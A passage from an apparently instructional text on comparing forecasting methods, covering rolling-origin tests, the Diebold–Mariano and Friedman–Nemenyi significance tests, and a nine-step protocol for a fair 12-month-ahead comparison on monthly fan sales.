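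The rolling test takes longer. At the 2.4 seconds per monthly series that Ebrahim and colleagues measured for AutoARIMA, 13 cut-offs on 1,000 series would take about nine hours on one processor core. A faster version chooses the orders at the first cut-off and then updates only the coefficients. The cement example uses a single cut-off at the end of 2007, just before the financial crisis. Both models' test errors were about twice their training errors, so the result may reflect that period more than the general merits of either model.

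### Is the difference larger than luck?

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two sets of forecasts of the same values. For each date, the researcher calculates the loss of each forecast, such as its squared error, and takes the difference. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the differences average zero in the long run. For *n* forecasts made H steps ahead, the statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(g(0)+2g(1)+\dots+2g(H-1)\big)/n}},$$

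where d̄ is the mean difference, g(0) is the variance of the differences and g(k) is their autocovariance at lag k. In a long series, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The formula includes autocovariances because forecasts made several steps ahead overlap. If a researcher has 36 one-step forecasts, and the differences in squared error have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 15/√36 = 2.5 and the statistic is 1.6, which is not significant. If the same figures came from 12-step forecasts at 36 successive cut-offs, neighboring forecasts would share 11 of their 12 monthly shocks, so the autocorrelation of the differences might fall in a straight line from 1 to zero at lag 12. The sum in the formula would be 12 times g(0) and the standard error 8.7. The statistic would drop to 0.46, because the 36 overlapping forecasts contain only about as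 much information as three separate ones.

For many methods and many series, rank-based tests are more convenient. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each series and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, the Nemenyi test shows which pairs differ. With K methods and N series, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical distance,

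$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6N}},$$

where *q* depends on K and is 2.85 for six methods at the 5% level. Comparing six methods on the 101 US economic series from the previous section would give a critical distance of 0.75, which is a large gap when ranks run only from 1 to 6. The formula also assumes independent series, which these are not, so the real threshold would be higher.

Ranks don't depend on the units of the series, but they ignore the size of the errors. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a method can rank first by winning narrowly on nearly every series while failing badly on one. Researchers should report average errors as well, and they should correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, for example, lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 when a researcher compares a new method with ten rivals. In very large collections of series, even a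 difference too small to matter can be statistically significant.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The steps below use the ten years of monthly fan sales to forecast 12 months ahead. They work the same way for a thousand products.

1. Write down the task before running anything: the horizon, the data available at the moment of each forecast, how often each method may re-estimate, and the main error measure. Choose RMSE or RMSSE if the user needs the mean, and MASE if the median will do.

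2. Divide the dates into two periods. Use cut-offs at months 72 to 84 for tuning, so that the forecasts end by month 96. Keep cut-offs at months 96 to 108 for the final test.

3. Do all preprocessing separately at each cut-off, using only the data up to that month. This covers seasonal adjustment, scaling, smoothing and the decision to take logarithms.

4. Include simple benchmarks. Run the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, ETS, Theta, an automatic seasonal ARIMA search with s = 12, and the average of the last three. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) proposes similar standards for weather forecasts, which developers should compare with the usual weather for the season or the latest conditions, and with leading open-source models.

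5. Give every method the same information. If the trees receive prices or holidays, add them to the ARIMA model as regressors. If the data have several seasonal cycles, add Fourier terms.

6. Tune every method on the tuning period with similar effort, and record how many settings each one tried. If the full ARIMA search is too slow, reduce the number of candidate orders before removing the seasonal terms.

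7. Run the final test once, with all methods forecasting the same 12 months from the same cut-offs. If a pretrained model may have seen the test months, add a test on data from after its training ended.

8. Score the forecasts by horizon as well as overall, since a method can be best one month ahead and worst at 12. Use the Diebold–Mariano test on a single series, and average ranks with a critical distance on a collection. The 13 final cut-offs for the fan sales overlap so heavily that they amount to only about one independent test, so a small difference there means nothing.

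9. Publish the selected orders, the software versions, the code and the results for each series. Report every failed or timed-out fit and the forecast that replaced it. Disclose any choice made after seeing the test scores, which *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* also asks of developers. One of its examples describes a rainfall model that performed well on a supposedly held-out period and much worse once in use.
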